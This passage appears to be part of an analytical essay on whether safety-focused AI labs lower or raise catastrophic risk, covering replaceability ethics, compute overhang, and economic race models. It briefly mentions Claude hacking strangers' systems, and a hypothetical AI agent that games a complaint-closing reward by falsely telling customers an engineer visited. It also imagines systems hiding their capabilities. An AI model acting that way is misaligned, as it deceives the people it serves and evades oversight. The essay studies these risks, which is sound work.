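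Karnofsky told his interviewer that he was not neutral because of his job and his marriage. His description of the other companies is also dated. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026. Their praise did not commit them to slowing down, and neither man had yet given up a lead. But if they meant it, the race among the American companies now looks more like a coordination problem than it did to Karnofsky a year earlier, which weakens any defence of racing that relies on rivals being reckless.

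### The same reasoning at OpenAI and DeepMind

In 2015 Altman, who wanted somebody other than Google to build AI first, gave Musk a short version of this defence. OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter, arguing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effects on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It included a limit on competition in this argument, promising that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project.

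DeepMind's version of the argument relied more on the knowledge gained from building AI. Shane Legg doubted the value of abstract safety work, and Anthropic's staff later gave a similar reason for working with large models. They said nobody had a good theory of these models, so the best way to learn about them was to run experiments. Demis Hassabis also won a pledge from Google on military use, which is the kind of influence a careful builder hopes to have, although the pledge did not last.

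DeepMind and the early OpenAI mostly hoped to make AI safe by developing advanced AI first, while Anthropic hopes to do it by being copied. The difference matters because a company doesn't have to win the race to be copied. In practice the two aims are hard to separate. Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing, but Karnofsky says Anthropic "should care a lot about winning the race".

### What has to be true for the argument to work

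All these versions depend on the same comparison. Suppose a new company's presence makes each step of AI progress more dangerous by a fraction *a*, because everyone has less time to prepare for it. Suppose its safety work and its influence on others make each step less dangerous by a fraction *s*. The company lowers the total risk only if

(1 + *a*) × (1 − *s*) < 1.

If the added hurry makes each step 10% more dangerous, the company's good influence must make each step just over 9% less dangerous to compensate. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why imitation by other companies matters so much to the defenders' case. A company responsible for a fifth of the danger could halve the risk from its own models and still reduce the total by only 10%, which would barely offset the danger added by hurrying. It could reduce the total further by persuading the whole industry to adopt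 a modest improvement.

*My understanding of Anthropic strategy* argues that Anthropic could bring AGI forward by months or even years and still do good, as long as it brought forward a solution to the safety problem by more. For that to happen, its leaders would have to keep track of which work speeds up the field, and give up profit, brilliant researchers or investors' goodwill when necessary.

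No company has published estimates of both how much its entry makes AI safer and how much it speeds up the danger. Amodei points to Anthropic's record instead, and in October 2026 he had to defend that record in public.

### Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine recent actions by Anthropic that he found hard to reconcile with its reputation. Amodei replied that many of them followed from the strategy Anthropic had held for years, and that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list and much of Amodei's reply.

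Four of Calvin's points concerned speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and had Claude leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business. Two more points concerned weaker rules, including the revised responsible scaling policy, which dropped the company's promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that a model was safe enough. Amodei said the company needed the flexibility.

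He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. It had told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained the incidents in which Claude hacked into strangers' systems, a claim it later withdrew. It had said that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also drafted a bill that would have overridden important parts of state AI laws.

He contrasted these with nine decisions from the same year that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included its support for SB 53, its strict biological safeguards, its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies and its support for limits on chip exports. He said Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back. Ben Thompson was more suspicious. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, he sympathised with cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings about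 its own models as marketing, and noted that it released a version of Mythos with guardrails two months after announcing that Mythos was too dangerous for the public.

Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real and substantial, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them. The sacrifices are fairly good evidence that the company will give things up for safety, but much weaker evidence about whether its rivals changed their behaviour in response, as the strategy requires.

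### No obvious place to stop

The argument can justify almost any amount of competition. If a company's influence grows as it gets closer to the front, then every better model, larger computer and new customer also counts as a gain for safety. A company that believed this would do what Calvin's first four complaints describe, but so would a company that only wanted to win. The argument needs a point at which the harm from added speed outweighs the benefit of added influence, and Amodei doesn't say where that point is. His promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible covers only the extreme case. The old scaling policy set a more practical limit, so its loss is more serious than a change of paperwork.

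A second difficulty is that each company judges for itself how responsible it is. Soares observes that AI company leaders generally say they can race more safely than their competitors. They can't all be the safest, but the belief gives each of them a reason to race. A defender can reply that a company only needs to be safer than whoever would have taken its place, but the company still decides for itself whether it meets that lower standard. Karpf, who thinks the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, points out that Amodei was proposing rules for a race his own company was winning.

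Anthropic has accepted some outside checks, including embedded evaluators and a trust that elects most of its board and has no financial stake in the company. Doubts among its own staff are a less reliable check, because people who take a job at Anthropic mostly agree with its strategy already. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* reports that such doubts had sometimes delayed a decision, but its author could not tell whether they had changed one.

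### What a critic concedes

CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but accepts that lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and that Anthropic has one of the very few fully worked-out plans for it. CA23 also says that Anthropic's models are "obviously" better behaved in everyday use than OpenAI's, and that the company has probably led competitors to improve some safety practices they would otherwise have left alone, which is the central claim of the race to the top. CA23 even allows that people today are not very moral, and that this could give Anthropic a plausible motive for gathering power.

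CA23 concedes that Anthropic's strategy might be the best available if there is hardly any risk that AI systems will turn out to have harmful aims of their own. Anthropic's leaders seem to lean towards thinking the risk is that low. According to *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, an outsider's reconstruction of the company's beliefs, they think that keeping even superhuman AI under control is "probably not that hard". They worry more about dictators and criminals misusing AI, and want to stay at the frontier so that they have a say when governments decide what to do with it.

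Mowshowitz thinks people's opinion of Anthropic depends largely on whether they believe diligent work is enough to make AI safe. If safety mainly requires people who care and do their jobs extremely well, then a company like Anthropic could supply what is missing, and more such companies would help. If the problem is much harder, diligence won't be enough, and faster progress would take away years that researchers needed to find something better. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

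## The case that the technology was coming anyway

Altman told Musk in 2015 that AI was probably going to happen anyway, and Anthropic calls itself a bet that makes sense if that is true. People who take this view think the founders changed who built advanced AI, and how carefully, far more than whether or when it arrived. They defend it with two arguments. The replacement argument is that others would have built large language models if these companies had not, so the founders barely changed the timing. The overhang argument is that the founders did change the timing, but that starting early was safer because chips would have been cheaper later and progress would have been faster. The two arguments don't fit together well, because if Google would have done the same things in the same years, the founders did not prevent a late start.

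### Google already had the parts

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models by enlarging its main rival's published design. Google also designed its own AI chips and built large chatbots that it did not release to the public.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) lends this argument some support. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards new algorithms largely as discoveries "along the path of scaling", and says that progress on them tends to go with access to computing power. If he is right, whoever has enough computing power will find the important ideas, and computing was getting cheaper for everyone. But he also writes that from about 2017 OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned to use, because it thought this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence AGI. Google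 had the means but did not make the same bet, even after seeing GPT-3. Its record is therefore much better evidence that the technology would have come eventually than that it would have come at about the same time.

Individual engineers also use the replacement argument when they say that a lab would hire someone else. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points out that many firms have no fixed number of posts and hire every good candidate they can find, so one more recruit makes the firm bigger. Even where the number of posts is fixed, the replacement leaves another job open, which somebody else then takes. Todd (2012), in *The Replaceability Issue in the Ethics of Career Choice*, argues that one has to follow this whole chain. If it ends with a physicist moving into AI, the field has gained a researcher.

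### A history without the founders

One writer in the AI safety movement has imagined how AI would have developed if nobody had worried about its dangers. In this alternative history, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, never talks to Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist.

In this counterfactual, Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies develop AI more slowly through the 2010s. They fill their data centres with AI chips years later than they actually did, and they use AI to route traffic and sell advertising rather than to play televised Go matches. Researchers working on machine translation still invent the transformer, but nobody talks about general intelligence or making models ever larger.

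Cloud companies then start selling crude language models as another piece of office infrastructure. They skip the expensive training on human preferences, so the models have few safeguards beyond the terms of service. During the pandemic, purchasing departments find that a model can negotiate prices better than the typical person. The public doesn't notice until 2025, when language models take over back offices in a "productivity spring".

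Accidents follow, as when a telecom company rewards its AI agent for closing complaints quickly and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. Companies respond to such failures by adding monitoring screens, and nobody calls for a pause. Hobbyists training on stolen data discover that far larger models work much better, and the big firms quietly copy them. By then chips are so plentiful that a model the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more.

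By the start of 2027, companies are spending billions to build models with 2027 hardware, and they immediately start using "GPT-6 level" systems internally. Outsiders think progress has stalled, partly because the systems hide what they can do. People begin to treat safety as urgent only after they have handed over much of their infrastructure to AI.

The author admits that "none of this is evidence" and offers the story as a warning against an equally fictional assumption, that without these labs AI would have advanced slowly and given researchers more time to make it safe.

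The story has some large gaps as an answer to the critics. Large models still arrive years late in it, so the critics' main point about timing stands. The story also removes the worry about AI along with the companies, whereas the critics wish only that frightened people had stayed out of building AI. Those people could still have done research, written books and pressed governments for rules. And some of the sudden speed at the end comes from an extra assumption that ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to other firms during the pandemic. This removes a bottleneck that might otherwise have slowed everyone down.

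### How waiting could make progress more abrupt

An overhang is the gap between the largest model that existing chips and money would allow and the largest that anyone has trained. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on each training run and the price of computation halves every two years. The same money then buys twice as much computation after two years, four times as much after four and eight times as much after six. If the company starts now and trains a model every two years, it produces models of size 1, 2, 4 and 8, and researchers get two years to study each before the next. If it waits six years, its first model can be size 8.

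In this example the size-8 model arrives in year six either way, and waiting only deprives researchers of the three smaller models they could have learned from. This is the overhang argument at its most attractive, but it assumes a fixed budget. If the first model impresses investors so much that they offer $1 billion for the next one, the company trains a size-20 model in year two. Early success did raise budgets in roughly this way, so starting early brought forward the large models as well as the small ones.

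OpenAI made the argument publicly in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which reports that many at the company thought it would be safest if AGI came soon and takeoff, the step from the first AGI to much more powerful systems, was slow. They thought that if AGI came early there would be "less of a compute overhang" (spare computing power that could speed up takeoff), and that a slow takeoff would give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment. OpenAI added that a gradual transition would let institutions adapt and put regulation in place while the stakes were still fairly low.

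Early AGI may not be worth having even if it leads to a slower takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also states the assumption that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it, but acknowledges that a long wait might still bring larger gains in safety.

One man who defended OpenAI's record online thought that most safety research done before large language models was a dead end, so building them early had wasted few useful years. Another participant in the discussion distinguished the date when researchers can first make real progress on safety from the date when AGI arrives. He guessed that language models come a fairly predictable number of years before AGI, because they are useful enough to drive its development. If so, OpenAI moved both dates forward and left the time between them about the same, so researchers neither lost nor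 gained many of their most valuable years. Governments would still have lost earlier years in which they could have written laws and negotiated treaties that did not depend on what AI turned out to look like.

There is little precedent for a large overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers what would happen if governments banned AI progress for five years while chips kept improving, then looks for similar bursts of catch-up growth in other technologies. Its short answer is "No". Land speed records came closest, but the burst did not last, and few people tried hard to break the records. None of these technologies had an input that improves as fast as computer chips, so the comparison is evidence against a sudden jump but does not rule it out.

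### Does buying chips close the gap?

The overhang argument depends on chips getting cheaper while AI developers wait. But the developers are now among the chipmakers' biggest customers, and their spending pays for new factories and better designs. In an online argument about Anthropic, one critic pointed out that Nvidia and its suppliers had invested more because of the boom after ChatGPT. A defender agreed that AI chips were more advanced as a result, but still thought that developing language models earlier meant a slower takeoff. The critic admitted having no sound way to model it.

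Suppose existing chips would allow a training run ten times as large as any so far. A company that carries out that run closes the gap between the largest run possible and the largest completed. If it then pays for ten times as many chips and trains on them as they arrive, the gap stays closed, but much larger models come sooner. If it stops training after an accident or a treaty while factories keep delivering chips, the gap opens again, and the next developer to start can use far more computing power than if the company had never existed.

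DeepMind and the early OpenAI were closer to the first situation, because they trained largely on chips that video games and other markets had already paid to develop. A company that signs deals for $500 billion of computing power, as Anthropic has, is also adding to the stock of chips that a later pause would leave idle. It could switch the chips that serve its customers to training, or use them to run many copies of an AI that does AI research.

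A financial crash could have a similar effect. In a Federal Reserve note, Li (2026) writes that many earlier general-purpose technologies, such as canals and railways, brought "massive capital overhang", meaning more capacity than anyone could use profitably. If AI investors have also overbuilt, a developer who arrives after a crash could buy computing power very cheaply.

This makes slowing down harder to arrange. Pachocki now writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns become common. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. If they limited training but kept buying chips, they would create the overhang OpenAI had warned about, and could then cite it as a reason not to pause for long.

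### Glover's weapons scientist

The replacement argument is much older than the debate over AI labs. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas-chamber supervisor at Bergen-Belsen could say the same. Yet he finds the argument very hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences.

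He rejects the usual reply, "What if everyone did that?", because it leaves out the scientist's circumstances. The question should be what would happen if every biologist took such a job when an equally good one would otherwise take it, and the answer is the same as for one scientist. Ignoring what others will do can be disastrous. A country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then be destroyed by those that had not.

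Glover puts more hope in counting the choice's other effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for useful research that the other candidates might never have done. Taking the job makes weapons work a little more respectable among colleagues who trust the scientist's judgement. Refusing makes it less respectable, and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person who acts makes others more likely to follow, as when people sell a falling currency.

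These effects are easy to find in AI. Alarmed founders made building AGI look acceptable to other alarmed people, and the founding of each lab gave somebody a reason to start the next one. Glover concedes that, despite such effects, an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the weapons job. But a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, and Musk and Altman were much closer to Russell in prominence.

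MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, defends the argument more warmly. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she saves only one extra life a week. The same comparison can excuse working in a harmful industry. His best example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill's reasoning would favour a safety-minded lab that did the dangerous part of the work more slowly than its replacement. OpenAI enlarged its models sooner than Google was willing to, so OpenAI's defence has to rest on the good it did in other ways.

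Showing that another supplier exists also doesn't prove that a sale makes no difference. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen discusses Philip Hammond, a British foreign secretary who played down the use of British tear gas against protesters in Hong Kong by saying the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen argues that one must also know how much the other sellers would have supplied, when, and at what price, because cheaper weapons leave a regime with money to buy more. He adds that customers usually pick a supplier because it offers something the others don't.

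The labs' founders raised money and hired people on the promise that they would build AI differently from Google. That makes it hard for the labs to claim that their approach to safety is unique while also arguing that AI would have advanced just as fast without them.

Some people would refuse the weapons job whatever the expected consequences. Glover discusses Alexander Solzhenitsyn's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through me, and objects that someone who follows it may avoid personal wrongdoing while leaving other people worse off. Budolfson, another philosopher, holds that the reason not to take part depends on how essential harm is to the act. On that view, working on AI is easier to justify than working on chemical weapons, because a company can sell a useful AI model without hurting anyone.

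### What a few years are worth

Someone else would eventually have made most inventions, so the strength of this defence depends on how soon they would have done it. Similarly, a murderer can't plead that the victim was going to die anyway, unless perhaps the victim had only minutes left. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a man who has drunk poison and will die in agony within minutes. Someone kills him at once and painlessly as a side effect of saving another person. Parfit thinks this does the dying man no harm. The verdict would be very different if the man had had ten more years to live.

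Bringing a dangerous technology forward can do harm even if somebody would have built it eventually, because it leaves less time to prepare. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by half a percentage point. A company that brings AI forward by two years then raises that chance by one percentage point, which is an expected loss of 80 million lives in a world of eight billion people. Earlier AI could also save lives through better medicine, and someone who thinks researchers learn nothing without powerful models would put the loss near zero. But they would have to argue for that, and the fact that AI was coming anyway is not enough to show it.

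Founders can't be certain what others would have done. If there was a 90% chance that Google would have moved just as fast, there was still a 10% chance that their company brought the danger forward. Parfit compares people who ignore small chances of great harm to nuclear engineers who ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

### When everyone makes the same argument

OpenAI's founders expected Google to build AGI, and Anthropic's founders expected OpenAI to. Each company that enters because others are building AI gives those others better grounds for making the same argument. The replacement argument assumes that a person's own choice won't change what others do. That is reasonable for one job applicant among thousands, but much less so for a few companies that watch each other closely.

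Parfit uses an example to show what is wrong with arguing that a harm would have happened anyway. Two people each do something that would have been enough to kill a third. He accepts that neither of them individually harms the victim, who would have died anyway, but he thinks both act wrongly because together they harm the victim. To identify the members of such a group, he looks for the fewest people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

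If OpenAI and Google would each have built dangerous AI whatever the other did, both belong to that group. OpenAI could claim not to belong only if it would not have built dangerous AI had Google held off. Altman suggested roughly this in his 2015 email, but it fits badly with OpenAI's decision to build GPT-3 while Google was holding back.

Suppose instead that every company would stop if the others did. Then they could all build AI or all hold off, and in either case no company could improve matters by changing course alone. Parfit argues that in such a situation, making the best choice given what everyone else is doing is not enough, and that people who could have persuaded the group to do something better should have done so. Karnofsky would answer that no one could persuade the companies to hold off, because too many of the people building AI want to race.

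*Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College teaching summary of Glover's essay, raises a related worry that people who accept this kind of reasoning will use bad versions of it to excuse terrible things. Glover thought a person could consistently follow a moral view while keeping it secret so that others would not misuse it. AI companies can't keep their reasoning secret, because they have to explain to recruits and investors why they exist, and some of those people go on to start their own companies.

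The number of companies also affects how easily they could all stop. One critic of Anthropic argues that without it, anyone trying to end the race would have one fewer company to deal with. Someone who disagreed compared the situation to two snowballs rolling down a hill, where stopping only one might let the other grow faster until nobody could stop it. The founders probably had their best chance of an agreement early on, when few people were trying to build AGI and many of them knew one another.

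## What models and experiments say about one more competitor

Economists have modelled races between rival developers since the 1970s, at first to study patents and later to study technologies that could kill everyone. Their models show what someone has to assume to claim that another competitor makes the danger arrive sooner or makes everyone more careless. They can't show how any particular AI company affected the others.

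### How much sooner the first success comes

Suppose *n* firms are looking for the same invention, and each finds it at a constant rate of *h* per year, independently of the others. Together they succeed at a rate of *nh*, so the first success comes after 1/(*nh*) years on average. With *h* = 0.1, the average wait is ten years for one firm, five for two, 3.3 for three and 2.5 for four. The third firm brings the invention forward by 20 months and the fourth by another ten.

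Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980) wrote early models of this kind. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that these models relate market structure to the intensity and speed of research, and that each firm decides once how much to invest. The models don't include any danger from research, so they are relevant only to its speed.

The simple formula exaggerates the effect of a newcomer that repeats what others are doing. If half of the third firm's work duplicates the other two's, the combined rate is 0.25 and the wait is four years, so its entry saves one year instead of 20 months. Akcigit and Liu's *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (2013) gives a reason to expect a lot of duplication. A firm benefits when its competitors pursue dead ends, so it keeps quiet about the ones it has found, and the others waste time and money on them.

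A newcomer may also take its researchers and chips from the existing firms. If total effort stays the same, the combined rate stays at 0.2 and the invention comes no sooner. Even if the newcomer adds computing power to the total, the returns diminish. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a lab has to use four times as much computing power on research to double its pace.

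The rivals' response can matter as much as the newcomer's own work. If a third firm frightens the other two into working 30% harder, the combined rate rises to 0.36 and the wait falls to 2.8 years. If the other two become discouraged and cut their efforts by a fifth, the wait is 3.8 years. Economists have modelled both reactions, including races in which firms that fall behind become discouraged. The critics think ChatGPT frightened OpenAI's rivals into working harder.

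### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, models how competition affects the care teams take over safety. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team is randomly assigned an ability between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster. When *μ* is large, ability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when *μ* is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more able one.

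Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *seε*/*μ*. The extra risk costs it something only if it would have won anyway, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

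*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. The gain from cutting a corner doesn't depend on the number of teams, but each team has less to lose as more join, because a team with many rivals would probably have lost anyway.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability, and for teams that know everybody's. With an enmity of one half, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

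| Whose ability each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | three | five | *μ* = 4, two teams | three | five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 33% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own | 56% | 63% | 72% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 53% | 67% | 12% | 17% | 27% |

Extra teams raise the danger in most of these cases. Where teams know nothing and ability matters a lot, extra teams make no difference until a ninth joins, because before then no team benefits from skimping on safety. And where each team knows only its own ability, a third team can make the race safer. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the best of them is weak. But at this level of enmity, a third team helps only if the danger with two teams was already below about 10.5%, so anyone who thinks the danger from AI is high has little reason to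 expect a third team to reduce it.

More knowledge of the teams' abilities mostly increases the danger. When everyone knows everyone's ability, the strongest team sets its safety level according to its lead over the runner-up, and takes large risks if the lead is small. A newcomer that nearly catches the leader can therefore make the outcome more dangerous without winning.

The teams in the model differ only in ability. They all dislike each other equally and think a disaster equally bad, so the model can't represent a team that enters the race because it is more afraid than the rest, which is how the labs' founders saw themselves. Each team also chooses its safety level only once and can't respond when a rival becomes more careful.

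### When more competitors make a race safer

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which any developer can cause the disaster, including one that would have lost. Each developer decides how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes the technology stronger and improves the developer's chance of winning a prize. But the disaster hits everyone if the least restrained technology crosses a threshold that nobody knows beforehand.

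A developer that is more careful than the least careful one lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All developers therefore end up equally careful, and the one that most wants to win alone determines how careful that is. Unless a safety-minded newcomer wants to win more than anyone else does, its preferences don't affect the outcome, and it takes the same risks as the competitors it set out to improve on.

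Yet Polborn found that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two competitors, provided that none of them wants to win more than it fears a catastrophe. In one version of his worked example, no developer values winning at more than a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, but small differences in product strength largely decide who wins. His formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two developers, 39% with three and 32% with five. With more rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to turn a loss into a win, but a catastrophe remains just as bad for each developer. A single developer would take no avoidable risk, so the avoidable risk arises only when a second one enters.

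These figures assume the developers settle on the safest arrangement they can sustain. Everyone being as reckless as possible is also an equilibrium, because no developer gains by being careful alone.

A year later, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about adding competitors. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Restraint uses no resources directly in Polborn's earlier model, whereas here safety takes resources away from speed. The newer assumption seems closer to the position of an AI company deciding how to use its chips, which is a reason to give the 2026 result more weight.

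The 2026 model also has a critical number of firms. When there are more firms than this, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." In the model, more money per firm always speeds up the race. Below the critical number, it also makes the outcome safer because firms spend some of it on safety, but above that number it makes the outcome more dangerous.

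This model partly supports the case for careful entrants. If one firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too. But a private company that can rewrite its own safety policy will find it hard to make that commitment credible. A cautious public project could also help in some circumstances.

### Does a shared danger restrain anyone?

Dziuda's explanation gives little reason to hope that fear will eventually make the companies stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the same reasoning further. In a race where the winner takes nearly everything and everyone shares the catastrophe, each player counts the harm from the catastrophe whether it deploys its AI or waits. That harm therefore cancels out of the decision, so a larger catastrophe deters nobody. It also widens the range of conditions in which players deploy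 despite expecting a loss.

This is a mathematical version of the replacement argument, and it has the same weakness. The harm from a catastrophe cancels out only if the player's waiting does nothing to make the catastrophe less likely. Fudenberg and Koh assume that waiting can reduce the risk, and they get a different answer. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. Danger begins when the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety researchers can handle. The firms care only about their profits, which a disaster would end permanently for both.

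In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms race if the danger is low enough. If it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm does better by holding back. In between, they may race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research makes holding back easier to sustain, which is an argument for a newcomer that contributes a lot of it. But the model includes only two firms, so it can't show whether adding a third would stop them from holding back.

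Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival notices. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found knowledge harmful, but in a model where teams can't respond to one another. AI companies watch each other for years and change their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to whether openness would help them slow down.

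Gan models three labs in the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common limit on how much of their computing power they use to make AI more capable, it lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%. A lab that speeds up improves its own odds of winning the prize but bears only part of the danger it creates. Adding labs makes each one less willing to accept delay. Each may still devote less of its computing power to research, but the total risk rises in the cases Gan calculated.

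In this model, one careful lab achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. This is evidence against relying on a good example alone, though the example still has some effect. Gan also finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. He notes that in practice labs publish their research late and leave things out.

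The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose how strongly the labs respond to the prize so that they would race at that speed. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no value for the strength of that response makes the model fit.

Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately first. Releasing first wins customers, which can make both firms release too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a release also shows the other firm whether the technology is safe. If private tests reveal little, each firm may wait to learn from its rival's release. In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, so the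 findings fit chatbots better than an AI that might escape human control.

### A break-even example

Most of these models add a competitor that resembles the others, as does *To regulate or not* (2019). In its model, a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that always skimps on safety, and that team wins. Founders who enter a field because they fear it say they are different from their competitors, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that if only the cautious hold back, the least cautious may end up with the most powerful systems.

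Suppose two companies are racing, and whichever wins has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A careful third company joins. Its own chance of causing a disaster is 10%, and it wins a third of the time. If the other two carry on as before, the total risk falls from 30% to about 23%. If they respond by taking less care, so that their risk rises to *r*, the total becomes

(1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × *r*).

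This stays below 30% only while *r* is below 40%. If competition also pushes the newcomer's own risk up to 20%, the limit falls to 35%. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much carelessness a careful company can provoke before it does more harm than good. That amount is much smaller for a company that seldom wins. If the newcomer keeps its risk at 10% but wins only one race in six, the limit is 34%.

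The models differ on whether one more competitor raises or lowers the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding an ordinary third team to two teams with a 30% danger raises the danger to 53% if nobody knows anyone's ability. With an enmity of one half, it rises to about 41% if teams know their own ability and 40% if they know everyone's. In Polborn's example, the danger falls to 28%. The result therefore depends on how competitors actually respond, which theory can't settle.

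The example also assumes that the founders would otherwise have had no influence on AI. If they would instead have stayed at one of the two companies and reduced its risk from 30% to 20%, the average risk without the new company would have been 25%. For the new company to lower that average, its rivals' risk would have to stay below 32.5%. But the example leaves out the race to the top, which could bring the rivals' risk below 30% and make the case for the new company much stronger.

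A more serious difficulty is that the danger may not end when one company wins. Suppose both original companies build their AI whatever happens, and each independently has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 51%. Adding a third company with a 10% risk raises it to 56%. The third company can lower the total only by making the others safer, bringing their risk below about 26% each. Someone who expects the race to end with the first powerful AI should therefore view a careful entrant much more favourably than someone who expects many companies to go on building such systems for years.

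The example also leaves out the time lost for safety research. Gan assumes that each month of this research makes every later stage of development about 8% less dangerous. At that rate, a newcomer that brought each stage forward by three and a half months would cancel the improvement from 30% to 23%, even if its rivals took no less care. This calculation ignores that a shorter race also means fewer months of exposure to dangerous systems. Gan's rate also applies to a period when AI already does much of the research, and people working on safety in 2021 probably learned less in a month. But in the simple patent-race formula, a third firm shortened the race by 20 months, so the lost time could matter even if researchers learned much more slowly.

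### An experiment with two companies

Researchers can at least test whether people take more risks when a rival does. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported on a game in which people played rival technology companies (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, of whom 44% were South African and 11% Polish.

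Each player faced one competitor. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth onwards it had a 20% chance of ending. When it ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had played unsafe could lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this rose with the winner's share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

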